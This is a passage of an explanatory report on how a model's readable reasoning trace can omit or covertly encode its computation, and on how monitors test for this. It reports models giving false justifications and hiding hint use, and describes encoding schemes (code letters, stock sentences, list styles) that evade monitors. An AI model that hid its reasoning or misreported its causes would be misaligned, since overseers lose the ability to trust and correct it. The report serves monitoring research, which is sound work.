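# Encoded reasoning in readable text, and how to tell it from a summary that leaves things out

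## Two ways a readable reasoning trace can differ from the computation behind it

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes before it gives its answer. The model typically uses it to work through a task, such as planning a schedule or repairing a program, in ordinary language. Developers and safety researchers read these traces because a plan often appears in the text before the model acts on it. How far they can rely on the traces depends on how closely the text follows the computation that produces the answer.

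The text can leave out parts of the computation, much as the minutes of a meeting leave out most of what people said. It can also encode an intermediate result in its word choice or layout, where the model can use it but an ordinary reader can't see it. Omission is common. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that nobody has yet observed this kind of encoding in a production model, although experimenters have produced small versions of it on purpose. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because either could produce the same page of text.

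### How a model writes a trace

A language model handles text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. To produce one token, the program runs all the text so far, including the prompt, through a stack of numerical layers. This run, called a forward pass, yields a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass can perform only a limited number of calculation steps in sequence. The model can carry out longer calculations by writing intermediate results in its reasoning trace, since later passes take that text as input.

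Later passes use both the text and internal numbers that the network computed at earlier positions. Those numbers don't appear in the text, so a model can work something out and use it without writing it down.

The usual training does not rule this out. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Often the score depends only on the final answer, so training favors traces that help the model reach it, whether or not a human could reconstruct the reasoning from them. Developers may also score the trace itself. One commercial motive, according to *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025), is that users who see the reasoning prefer it to match their expectations.

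A monitor is a person or a model that reads traces to detect unwanted behaviour, such as writing code that passes the known tests without solving the problem. The rest of this report takes the position of a monitor reading a trace that is readable and looks harmless but does not plainly show all of the computation behind it.

### Omission, encoding and their neighbours

A lossy summary is a trace that omits part of the computation and carries no hidden information in its place. For example, if a model multiplies two numbers inside its forward passes and writes only the product, the reader can't recover the working from the text. The taxonomy *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* calls it "partial verbalization" when the network computes steps internally without writing them, and distinguishes this from encoding.

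In encoded reasoning, the text does contain the missing steps, but in a form the reader doesn't notice. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, take the term from earlier work by Lanham and colleagues and describe how it would work. When several wordings would serve the user equally well, the model's choice among them records an intermediate step, which the model later decodes to reach a better answer. Reasoning is encoded in this sense only if the reader misses the record and the model uses it.

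Skaf and colleagues include the same two requirements in their definition. They count a trace as steganographic for a given monitor if the monitor cannot detect the reasoning and the trace is "load-bearing", meaning that its particular tokens convey information the model needs. Whether a trace is steganographic therefore depends on the monitor. Theirs is a program that searches for forbidden strings, and in one experiment the model learned to track a coin by writing "R" and "L" where it had formerly written "Heads" and "Tails", which a string search would miss. A person who glanced at the trace would notice the odd letters and could probably guess the code within a few lines.

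Ciphered reasoning is reasoning in a visibly illegible format, such as text with every letter shifted thirteen places along the alphabet. It should have a separate name from encoded reasoning because readers can tell at once that they are missing something, whereas encoded reasoning looks like ordinary text.

Hiding a message is different from reasoning in hidden form. The model is given a value, such as a number or a password, and conceals it in a text without using the concealed value to compute anything. Schulz and colleagues explain that the two tasks require quite different work in a forward pass. Both require the model to encode a value while it continues the visible text, but hidden reasoning also requires it to recover its own previous value from the text and advance the calculation in the same pass. A demonstration that a model can hide a password is therefore weak evidence that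 it can hide its reasoning.

Some suspicious traces hide no intermediate results. A model can give false reasons, written to seem plausible to the reader. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) classifies these as "gaslighting", and *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* classifies them as "dazzling". A model can also slant its tone, describing one applicant in gloomier words than another, which *NEST* calls "dog-whistling". The slant may influence the decision, but any attentive reader can see it. A trace may also be filler that helps only because each extra token brings another forward pass, and so more room to compute. Replacing its words with others, or with a row of dots, would lose nothing. Skaf and colleagues call reasoning "internalised" when the computation happens in the forward passes and the choice of tokens is irrelevant, and call a trace "vacuous" when the model doesn't use it at all.

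Published work uses terms inconsistently. Two groups can use the same phrase, one for readable text and the other for unreadable text, and a reader who compares their main results without noticing this will draw the wrong conclusion.

| Work | Its term | What the term covers | Term used from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger and Greenblatt | encoded reasoning | steps concealed in the choice between equally good wordings | encoded reasoning |
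| Skaf and colleagues | steganographic reasoning | any reasoning that a given monitor misses and the model needs, code letters included | encoded or ciphered reasoning, depending on whether the text looks ordinary |
| Schulz and colleagues | steganographic reasoning | computing inside text that looks like ordinary work on another topic | encoded reasoning |
| Schulz and colleagues | encoded reasoning | reasoning in an illegible, unconcealed format | ciphered reasoning |
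| Karpov | encoded reasoning | covert and overt encoding together | encoded and ciphered reasoning |

From here on, "encoded reasoning" means only that the wording or formatting of readable text contains intermediate results that the model uses but an ordinary reader cannot use.

### Counting the bits

Information theory gives an exact way to distinguish omission from encoding. The entropy H(C) of an unknown quantity C is the uncertainty about it, measured in bits. If C has four equally likely values, its entropy is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the value. The mutual information between A and B is the drop in uncertainty about A when a reader learns B, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains given B.

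Let X be the prompt and C an intermediate result of the model's computation. Split the trace into its meaning M, which is what an ordinary reader takes from it, and its surface form S, which is the choice of words, order and layout that could vary while M stays the same. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

$$I(C;\,M,S \mid X) \;=\; I(C;\,M \mid X) \;+\; I(C;\,S \mid X, M).$$

The left side is everything the full text reveals about C. On the right, I(C;M|X) is the stated part, which anyone can read, and I(C;S|X,M) is the surface part, which is what the wording and layout add once the reader has the meaning. The missing part, H(C|X,M,S), is the uncertainty about C that remains after both. The three parts add up to H(C|X), the uncertainty about C for someone who has read only the prompt.

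A pure lossy summary has a surface part of zero and a nonzero missing part. In encoded reasoning, the surface part is positive and the model's later steps depend on S. A long trace can state some results, encode others and drop the rest.

For example, a company might give a model several thousand customer orders and ask it to choose one of four warehouses: north coast, north inland, south coast or south inland. To someone who has read the request but hasn't worked through the orders, the four are equally likely, so C holds 2 bits. The trace shows whether demand calls for a northern or a southern site but contains nothing about coast or inland, so only 1 bit is stated. The trace also contains a list of considerations, which is sometimes bulleted and sometimes numbered.

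In trace A, the list style is random. In trace B, the model uses bullets when it has settled on the coast and numbers when it has settled on an inland site, and a later pass recovers the choice from the list style. An ordinary reader who tries to name the warehouse before the answer appears will be right half the time with either trace, because the region leaves two candidates and the reader doesn't know the rule. A reader who knows the rule will be right every time with trace B but still only half the time with trace A.

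Encoding can also be partial. If the model in trace B followed its rule only 75% of the time, the surface part would shrink from 1 bit to about 0.19 bits, and a reader who knew the rule would name the right warehouse 75% of the time.

In a third possible trace, U (for "unused"), the list style follows coast and inland exactly as in trace B, perhaps because coastal sites mostly appeared in bulleted lists in the model's training texts. Later passes work out coast or inland again from the orders, so the list plays no part in the reasoning. The formula still gives a surface part of one full bit, as in trace B, and the list style still predicts the final answer perfectly.

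| | Trace A | Trace B | Trace U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated part | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Surface part | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Missing part | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary reader names the warehouse | half the time | half the time | half the time |
| Reader who knows the rule names it | half the time | always | always |
| Model's answer after somebody swaps the list style | unchanged | flips between coast and inland | unchanged |

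Only the last row separates B from U, and filling it in requires an experiment, not just observation. The experimenter changes the list style while keeping the prompt and the meaning fixed, then checks whether the answer changes. In the notation of causal inference, encoded reasoning requires that P(O | X, M, do(S = s)) varies with s, where O is the model's output and "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets.

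An experiment suggests that cases like Trace U occur in practice. Schulz and colleagues asked models to write a running calculation into the formatting of an unrelated text. In the failed attempts, the first few values were right and the rest were guesses. The researchers infer that the models had worked out the early values internally and only wrote them down, so correct values in the formatting did not prove that the models were using it to reason.

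The contrast between A and B also appears in a real experiment. Roger and Greenblatt gave GPT-3.5-Turbo political questions from users who described themselves only indirectly, with a birth year and a remark that they liked or disliked the president elected when they were a certain age. To flatter the user, the model first had to work out which of 18 elections the remark referred to. They trained it to open its reply with one of 18 stock sentences, one per election year. For example, "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" stood for 1972. A choice among 18 sentences can carry up to about 4.2 bits, but to the user they all read as filler. With this code, the model matched the user's politics more often than a model that answered directly. A control model, trained to open with one of the same 18 sentences picked at random, had no such advantage, so the gain came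 from the match between sentence and year rather than from the extra words. In two of the six training runs, the model failed to learn to use the code accurately.

Two things in the formula need care. The first is X. Sampling tokens is the only random step in a network, so the complete prompt and the text so far determine every internal number, including C. An ideal reader with a copy of the network and unlimited time could work out C exactly, and the missing part would be zero for every trace. In the political experiment, for example, the user's remark already determines the election year. X therefore has to mean what a reader learns from the prompt without redoing the network's computation. A more rigorous fix is to replace Shannon's measure with usable information, the amount that a reader with limited abilities can extract. The steganographic gap, which compares readers, is also based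 on usable information.

The line between M and S also depends on the reader. A cook takes the numbers on a list as the order of the steps, while someone skimming a memo takes nothing from them. Once a monitor learns the rule in trace B, it reads bullets as "coast", and the bit moves from the surface part to the stated part even though the text hasn't changed. Anyone who alleges encoded reasoning therefore needs to specify who the ordinary reader is. If that reader were a string search, almost any synonym would count as encoding.

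### The prisoners' problem

Steganography, the practice of hiding information in innocent-looking messages, is much older than language models and has a mathematical theory. Unlike encryption, which conceals what a message contains, it conceals that the message exists. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, describes wartime letters that spelled out a hidden message with the first character of each sentence. Postal censors sometimes deleted harmless-looking sentences at random in case they were part of such a message.

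Gustavus Simmons gave the problem its standard form in a paper he presented at a conference in 1983 and published in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, and the warden reads every letter between them. The plan fails if the warden notices any sign of a secret message, so their letters must look like those of prisoners with nothing to hide.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned the warden's job into a statistical test. Innocent letters follow a probability distribution P₀ and letters with hidden content follow a distribution P₁. The relative entropy

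$$D(P_0 \,\|\, P_1) \;=\; \sum_q P_0(q)\,\log_2 \frac{P_0(q)}{P_1(q)}$$

measures how far apart they are, and it is zero exactly when they coincide. At zero the scheme is perfectly secure, and the warden might as well toss a coin. If the relative entropy is at most ε, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε). For ε = 0.1 that is about 93%. Volume helps the warden: over 100 independent letters of this kind the floor drops to 2^(−10), roughly one in a thousand. Cachin illustrates the room for hiding with a set of digital images that look identical to the eye. A sender who may transmit any of them can let the pick carry a message, which is the relation of S to M in another medium.

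Hopper and colleagues replaced the all-powerful warden with one who has limited computing time. Their warden may sample innocent messages after any history of correspondence and may even choose which secrets the sender hides, but lacks the key that the prisoners share. A scheme is secure if such a warden flags innocent letters and letters with hidden secrets at practically the same rate. They proved that this is possible if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse) and the sender can sample from the distribution of innocent messages. The messages must also allow more than one wording, or the sender can't hide anything in them. A language model samples text by design, so it meets the sampling condition. The theorem doesn't establish whether a model can run the encoding inside its own forward passes, which has to be tested empirically.

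All of this theory assumes that P₀, the distribution of innocent messages, is known. Cachin assumes that every party knows the distributions, and warns that the theory's usefulness depends on how well the model of innocent messages fits real ones. For example, under the definition, random bits hide a message perfectly if innocent prisoners also send random bits, but no warden would let such letters through.

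The assumption fails for reasoning traces. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that the search for a reference is circular. Learning what innocent traces look like requires a collection of traces known to be innocent, but assembling that collection requires already being able to tell which traces are encoded. A collection from another model helps little, because normal reasoning text varies a good deal between models and between training procedures. Anwar and colleagues also note that bizarre wording is a poor guide to whether a trace is encoded, because harmless quirks of training can produce it and well-made encodings read like plain prose.

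The warehouse case shows that even a flawless reference could fail. Trace A and Trace B yield the same four possible pages, north or south with bullets or numbers, each with probability one quarter. The relative entropy between the two distributions is zero, so a warden with a million traces and a complete description of innocent behaviour could not tell the traces apart using the text alone. They differ in how the text relates to C and to the answer, so the evidence has to come from those relationships.

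### What a monitor can get from a trace

The same tools show what any monitor needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, write Z for the whole trace, O for the output and Y for the property that the monitor looks for, which depends on the output and perhaps on the prompt. They compare the best possible monitor that reads prompt and trace with the best possible monitor that reads the prompt alone. The difference in accuracy, δ, is what the trace is worth, and it satisfies

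$$0 \;\le\; \delta \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}.$$

The ceiling limits the accuracy gain only when there is little information. With 0.01 nats of information (the formula requires natural-logarithm units), the trace can add at most 14 percentage points of accuracy. At one bit, the ceiling exceeds 100 points, so it no longer limits the gain.

If Y depends only on output and prompt, the chain rule also gives

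$$I(O;Z \mid X) \;=\; I(Y;Z \mid X) \;+\; I(O;Z \mid X,Y).$$

A useful trace must therefore share information with the output beyond what the prompt already supplies. Anwar and colleagues prove that this is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the shared information may concern an aspect of the output other than the one being monitored. Suppose a monitor has to predict whether the model will pick a coastal site. Trace A shares 1 bit with the output, but that bit is only about whether the site is in the north or the south, so even the best possible monitor stays at 50% accuracy. Trace B shares 2 bits, one of them about whether the site is coastal, which raises the best possible accuracy to 100%.

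An ordinary inspector with trace B stays at 50%. Anwar and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to two sources, the information gap and elicitation error. The information gap is the difference between the monitor's prediction of the output, given the prompt and trace, and the model's true behaviour. It is zero for trace A, because no one could predict better than even odds between coast and inland from that text, and 1 bit for trace B. Elicitation error occurs when the monitor would misjudge the property even if it saw the output, as when an inspector mistakes a port for an inland town. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger source with current models, whose ability to encode reasoning is limited, and they cite monitors that accepted misleading justifications. If a model did encode its reasoning, the information gap could become the larger source. A copy of the model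 used as its own monitor has no information gap by construction, but it can still misjudge what it reads.

The two kinds of trace need different fixes. Even a better monitor couldn't recover the coast from trace A, so the model would have to write more. The monitor is what needs to improve for trace B, since the text is already complete.

However, shared information does not show that the model uses the trace. Anwar and colleagues note that a trace meets their necessary condition even if it is an after-the-fact explanation or contains pieces of the output. Trace U is just as useful as trace B to an inspector who knows the rule. Rewriting the list at random would remove the inspector's clue in either case, but it would affect the model only with trace B, because the model could no longer recover which warehouse it had chosen.

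## Checking whether the trace left something out

A monitor rarely has an independent record of what influenced an answer, so it can't tell from the trace alone whether an influence is missing. Researchers get around this by adding a hint to the prompt, checking that it changes the answer, and reading the trace for any mention of it. They usually call a trace that mentions the hint "faithful", although the word properly means that a trace describes how the model actually reached its answer. Researchers disagree about whether leaving out the hint makes a trace unfaithful in that sense.

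### The hint test

In a typical version, the experimenter asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, say B. A second prompt repeats the question and adds a hint towards a different option, such as a line saying a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model doesn't switch to C, the experimenter discards the case because there is no evidence that the hint had an effect. If it does switch, a judge (usually another language model) checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The score is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint.

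Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. One of their hints was a pattern in the prompt, where the correct option always appeared in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern to a wrong answer, which cut accuracy by up to 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations justified the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

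In 2025 Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Some hints were more worrying than a professor's opinion, such as one that told the model it had gained unauthorized access to the system and then gave the answer. When the models used hints of that class, Claude mentioned them in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%.

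Acknowledgement rates vary widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six types of hint, and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates also depend on how acknowledgements are classified and which text is examined. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 switched answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the answers shown afterwards, so someone who reads only the final explanation will miss most of them.

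On a question with four options, a model that failed once may also get the right answer on a second try by chance, without using the hint. Its trace would then be accurate in leaving the hint out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, addressed this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* by using hard mathematics problems with integer answers. It kept only problems the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. METR also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many hints more than 85% of the time unless the prompt pushed it to use them. The test discards those runs, so its score describes a minority of the model's behaviour.

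### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network does many things in parallel, but a trace is written one word after another, so every trace has to leave something out. A trace that doesn't mention the hint may therefore be an incomplete summary whose remaining steps are accurate.

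They first reproduced the usual result with three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B), using three sets of multi-step reasoning questions and three hints. The professor hint was the sentence about Stanford, and the metadata hint put the answer in a block of XML tags. The black-square hint marked the correct option with black squares in a few worked examples, then marked the target option in the real question. In roughly 80% or more of the cases where the model switched its answer, the trace did not acknowledge the hint. With the metadata and black-square hints, this was true of nearly all traces.

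They then re-scored the failures with two other metrics. The first replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. On one question set, 58 of 95 failed traces passed for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares, while on another, none of 83 passed for Gemma with the professor hint. The second metric uses further training to make the model unlearn a single reasoning step, then has it answer without a trace. It counts the trace as faithful if unlearning any one of the steps changes the answer. Llama-3.2-3B passed in at least half of the usable cases on every question set and with every hint.

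The re-scoring shows that many of these traces contain steps that matter to the answer, so a trace can omit the hint and still affect the answer. It doesn't show that the traces disclosed what mattered most. The unlearning figures also depend heavily on the training rate. In trial runs with Gemma on one question set, raising the rate increased the share of passing traces from 3.3% to 100%, but at the highest rate about two thirds of the model's answers to other questions changed too. Zaman and Srivastava guarded against this by choosing rates that left at least 95% of other answers unchanged, but the share of passing traces still depends on the rate chosen.

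### Asking the model again

Their second experiment tests whether a missing acknowledgement turns up if the model gets more attempts. They sampled 128 traces for each hinted question. Let n be the number whose answer switched to the hinted option and c the number of those that acknowledge the hint. The new score, faithful@k, estimates the probability that at least one of k such traces acknowledges it:

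$$\text{faithful@}k \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{questions}}\left[\,1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\,\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that none of k traces, drawn without replacement, mentions the professor. Suppose 100 traces switched and 10 of them mention the professor. Then faithful@1 is 0.10. With 16 traces, the chance that none mentions the professor falls to about 0.16, so faithful@16 is about 0.84.

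With the professor hint, Gemma's score reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black squares hints, the curves stayed nearly flat. Zaman and Srivastava take the rising curves as a sign of incompleteness and the flat ones as closer to real unfaithfulness. They argue that if acknowledgements appeared at random, the curves for all three hints would rise similarly.

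That last argument is weaker than it looks. The formula can't produce a falling curve, and it produces a steep one whenever mentions are moderately common and spread over many questions. In Gemma's single-trace runs on the largest question set, 246 of 1,427 switched answers (17%) came with an acknowledgement of the professor. If each trace independently had a 17% chance of including one, a set of 16 traces would contain at least one acknowledgement 95% of the time. For metadata, the count was 10 of 2,282, and the same calculation gives about 7%. The difference between these two rates is therefore enough to explain why one curve is steep and the other is flat.

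A flat faithful@k curve also doesn't have to mean that the model never mentions the hint. If a model always mentioned the hint on 10% of questions and never on the rest, faithful@k would be 0.10 at every k.

The judge also makes errors. On 100 traces that the researchers labelled by hand, it detected only 5 of the 16 real acknowledgements and reported false ones in 9 of the 84 traces that had none. If false reports occurred independently at that rate, 16 attempts would produce at least one more than 80% of the time. The errors can't have been that uniform, because the Llama models stayed below 0.5 with the same judge. Still, retrying gives the judge more chances to report a false acknowledgement. Zaman and Srivastava did check their re-scoring (the dots and the unlearning) on a stricter set of traces that contained no hint words, and found the same pattern.

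For most questions, Gemma can write a trace that credits the professor, so an investigator who reruns a prompt may learn about an influence that the first trace left out. This doesn't help a monitor that sees only one trace, because the model never wrote the other fifteen. The results differed somewhat for Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, whose scores rose for all three hints, though less for metadata and black squares.

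### How a hint can act through a trace that omits it

The most informative of the three experiments measures how the hint reaches the answer. Write x for the plain prompt and z for the trace that the model writes after it, and x_h and z_h for the hinted prompt and its trace. Let p(prompt, trace) be the probability that the model gives the hinted option after reading both. Causal mediation analysis, a method for splitting an effect between routes, defines two quantities:

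$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x_h, z) - p(x, z)\,], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x, z_h) - p(x, z)\,].$$

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint to the prompt but keeps the trace the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves the hint out of the prompt but pastes in the trace the model wrote with it. If the probability of the hinted option is 10% with neither change, 25% with the first and 40% with the second, the direct effect is 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30.

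Zaman and Srivastava restricted this analysis to traces that never mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect with the metadata hint, and the reverse was usually true with black squares. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the direct route as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the trace, and by that description the metadata hint worked mostly through the shortcut. For Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect with metadata was negative, meaning that the hinted traces made the hinted answer less likely.

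An unmentioned hint can change the trace, and the changed trace can then change the answer. The sample traces suggest that this happens through ordinary, readable arguments, though it resembles encoding because the trace carries information about the hint without stating it. One question asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model reasons that the path must be complete and answers "closed". With a metadata hint towards "open", it reasons that the path must be unobstructed, and therefore open. Another question asks whether a coin can travel along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model reasons that the coin would meet resistance and probably sink, while with a hint it reasons that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along. These arguments are slanted, and one of them is bad physics, but anyone can read in them the information that changes the answer.

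Pasting in z_h changes the trace's meaning M and its surface form S together, so the experiment can't show whether S matters on its own. Part of the effect could also come simply from how the traces end. The sample traces end by naming the chosen option, and a trace that ends "the answer is A" would make A more likely whatever came before.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* measured how a hint's influence builds up over a trace. The experimenters gave a distilled 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 questions with a hint, attributed to a professor, towards a wrong answer, and collected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They cut each trace off at successive sentences, pasted each partial trace into a prompt without the hint, and had the model complete it 100 times. The longer the partial trace, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The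 paper suggests that the hint makes sentences favouring that answer slightly more likely throughout the trace, perhaps 10% instead of 5%, until the reasoning settles on it. A secret code would not need this gradual build-up, though the experiment doesn't rule one out.

Slanted reasoning can be hard to notice even when it is visible in the trace. In informal tests, the same experimenters showed hinted traces to stronger models and asked them to find the flaw in the logic. The models often accepted the flawed argument, even though they could easily answer the underlying questions on their own.

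Word counts distinguished hinted from unhinted traces better than reading did. A classifier using only word frequencies was 65–75% accurate, partly because hinted traces contained fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe". As with the list style in trace U, there is no evidence that the model itself uses this difference.

### Why models leave hints out

If traces omit hints because space is short, traces that omit them should be shorter than traces that don't. Anthropic found that the unfaithful traces were substantially longer on average, which counts against a simple compression explanation. The repeated sampling doesn't support that explanation either, since drawing more traces doesn't make any of them longer.

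Question difficulty is an obvious confounder for the length result, because Anthropic also found that models acknowledged the hint less often on harder questions, which plausibly take more words. The result also doesn't rule out another version of the compression explanation, in which the model chooses what to write by some standard other than completeness. A trace can then run to several pages on the question without mentioning the hint.

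*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes a standard for judging omissions. A model trained for correct answers writes what helps it get them: intermediate results, recalled facts, reminders of key points in a long prompt, and corrections of earlier mistakes. A hint such as "The professor said C" is usually none of these, because it is already in the prompt, takes no working out, and makes the answer no easier to reach when repeated. Hints that do appear often come after a "wait", when the model is reconsidering and the professor's opinion gives it a reason to change course.

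METR has the best evidence for this account. Its experimenters wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, including one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4002. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, its traces almost always showed the main steps of working out the clue or mentioned using one. The experimenters found three plausible exceptions in 21,272 such runs. The models were unreliable under a stricter rule that the trace must acknowledge the clue, even on hard clues, because the traces showed the working without that acknowledgement. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports a similar split across 11 models from six families, which followed simple hints silently but rarely followed hints that required computation.

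METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make models rely on the clues, and this may have made the models say more about the clues. Even so, the result narrows what "incomplete" can mean for these models' traces, which left out reasoning the models could do without writing but included most of the reasoning that required it.

Barez and colleagues accept part of the argument from incompleteness. They agree that a trace need not report every internal computation, and they cite Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. But they set four conditions for a trace that is supposed to explain an answer: its steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, the steps must include every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. A hint that changes the answer is surely a critical cause, so a trace that omits it fails the third condition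 even if every step it includes matters to the conclusion.

This disagreement is partly about a word, but what matters for a monitor is prediction. A reader of the trace about the unobstructed path can predict that the model will answer "open", but not that it would have argued for something else if the metadata had named another option. The partial account may be enough for checking one answer, but the missing cause matters more for judging what the model will do next time, and on that point Barez and colleagues have the better case. Their survey suggests that the distinction gets little attention. Of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, 217 made central claims that relied on traces as accounts of the model's internal computation.

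### False reasons

A false reason does more harm than an omission because it points the reader to a cause that wasn't operating, whereas an omission leaves the rest of the account intact. When Anthropic rewarded models for following deliberately wrong hints, the models learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they admitted it less than 2% of the time. They often invented a justification as well. In one illustration, a hint wrongly indicates that fish increases cancer risk, and the model argues at length in its trace that it does.

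Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found false reasons without planting any hint. They asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", repeating each question ten times. Answering Yes to both or No to both is a contradiction. They flagged a pair when accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general tendency to answer Yes or No to that type of question. Of 4,834 pairs, they flagged 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

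One pair of questions concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered No. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered No again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each trace looks reasonable by itself, but together they show that neither stated standard determined the answers, since a model that really went by hemispheres would have done so both times.

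A more mundane explanation is that changing the word order makes the model recall different facts. This may account for some of the pairs, such as those where the model gives a film a different release date when the question is reversed. But in a median of 18% of flagged pairs, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. Probes of the models' internal activations also detected part of the bias before the reasoning began. The very low rates, however, may be too high. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their question pairs are still ambiguous, so a rate of 0.04% may reflect a couple of bad questions.

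Trace length didn't explain these failures either, since its correlation with unfaithfulness was only 0.009. When the experimenters raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, the rate of unfaithfulness rose slightly. With the small budget, the model had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information, but with the large one it came up with reasons to answer Yes or No.

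Another kind of false account appeared in hard mathematics. On a Putnam competition problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example for n = 2, saw it fail, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The final answer was correct, but the trace contains no such examination, and the same model classed the step as invalid in a separate conversation. The model probably guessed and included the sentence about constraints because proofs usually have one, though it may have done something inside its forward passes that justified the step.

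Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a well-known mismatch between a model's account and its computation. The researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate falls in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1.

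Barez and colleagues put this case among the "latent shortcuts", which they label lossy but not false in their table. That seems too generous, because the model not only left out its two paths but also described a procedure that the researchers didn't find. Anthropic suggests this happened because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but learned to do arithmetic separately, by whatever method worked. The model gave its description after the answer, in reply to a question, so it is weaker evidence about traces that a model writes while working. But the case shows that an account can be wrong about the process without hiding a message or serving any purpose of the model's.

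To check for an omission, a monitor has to look for other influences by changing parts of the prompt and watching the answer. The monitor already has a claim to test when the suspected problem is a false reason. For example, if the trace gives hemispheres as what decides the question, the monitor can reverse the question and see whether they still decide it.

### Hidden content and the hint test

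None of these checks tests for encoded reasoning. In the hint test, the judge reads for meaning, so a hint that the model encoded counts as unmentioned, just like one it left out.

Suppose the warehouse request contains a stray note recommending the coast, and the note makes the model switch from an inland site to a coastal one. Consider three possible traces, none of which mentions the note. In the first, the model writes nothing about coast or inland, and a later pass picks the coast directly from the note. In the second, the model records the choice with bullets, as in trace B. In the third, it argues openly that ports make shipping cheaper. All three fail the hint test. The pasting experiment separates the first trace from the other two, because only the second and third would move the answer when pasted into a prompt without the note, but it can't separate the second from the third.

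A model is also unlikely to encode a planted hint. The hint stays in the prompt, available to every later pass, so the model gains nothing by copying it into the list style. Encoding would help if the model had to work out a result and couldn't easily work it out again, but the usual hints reveal the answer.

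## Checking whether the written text does any of the computing

Encoded reasoning requires the model to use its own text, which is why the list style in trace U didn't count. A monitor can therefore make progress by checking whether the model depends on the text at all, without looking for a code. Experimenters do this by removing the trace, replacing it with meaningless tokens, or changing a single value in it.

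### Answering without a trace

The no-trace baseline is a model's accuracy when it must answer immediately. To measure it, experimenters give the model an empty reasoning block or tell it to put the answer first, and check that it wrote no reasoning. They then compare this baseline with the model's accuracy on the same questions when it writes a trace.

If accuracy is the same with and without the trace, the model didn't need the trace for those questions, though it may still have used it, just as someone who can add in their head may use paper anyway. If accuracy is clearly higher with the trace, writing it helped, but the comparison can't show whether the gain came from readable steps, encoded steps, or just the extra forward passes that come with extra tokens.

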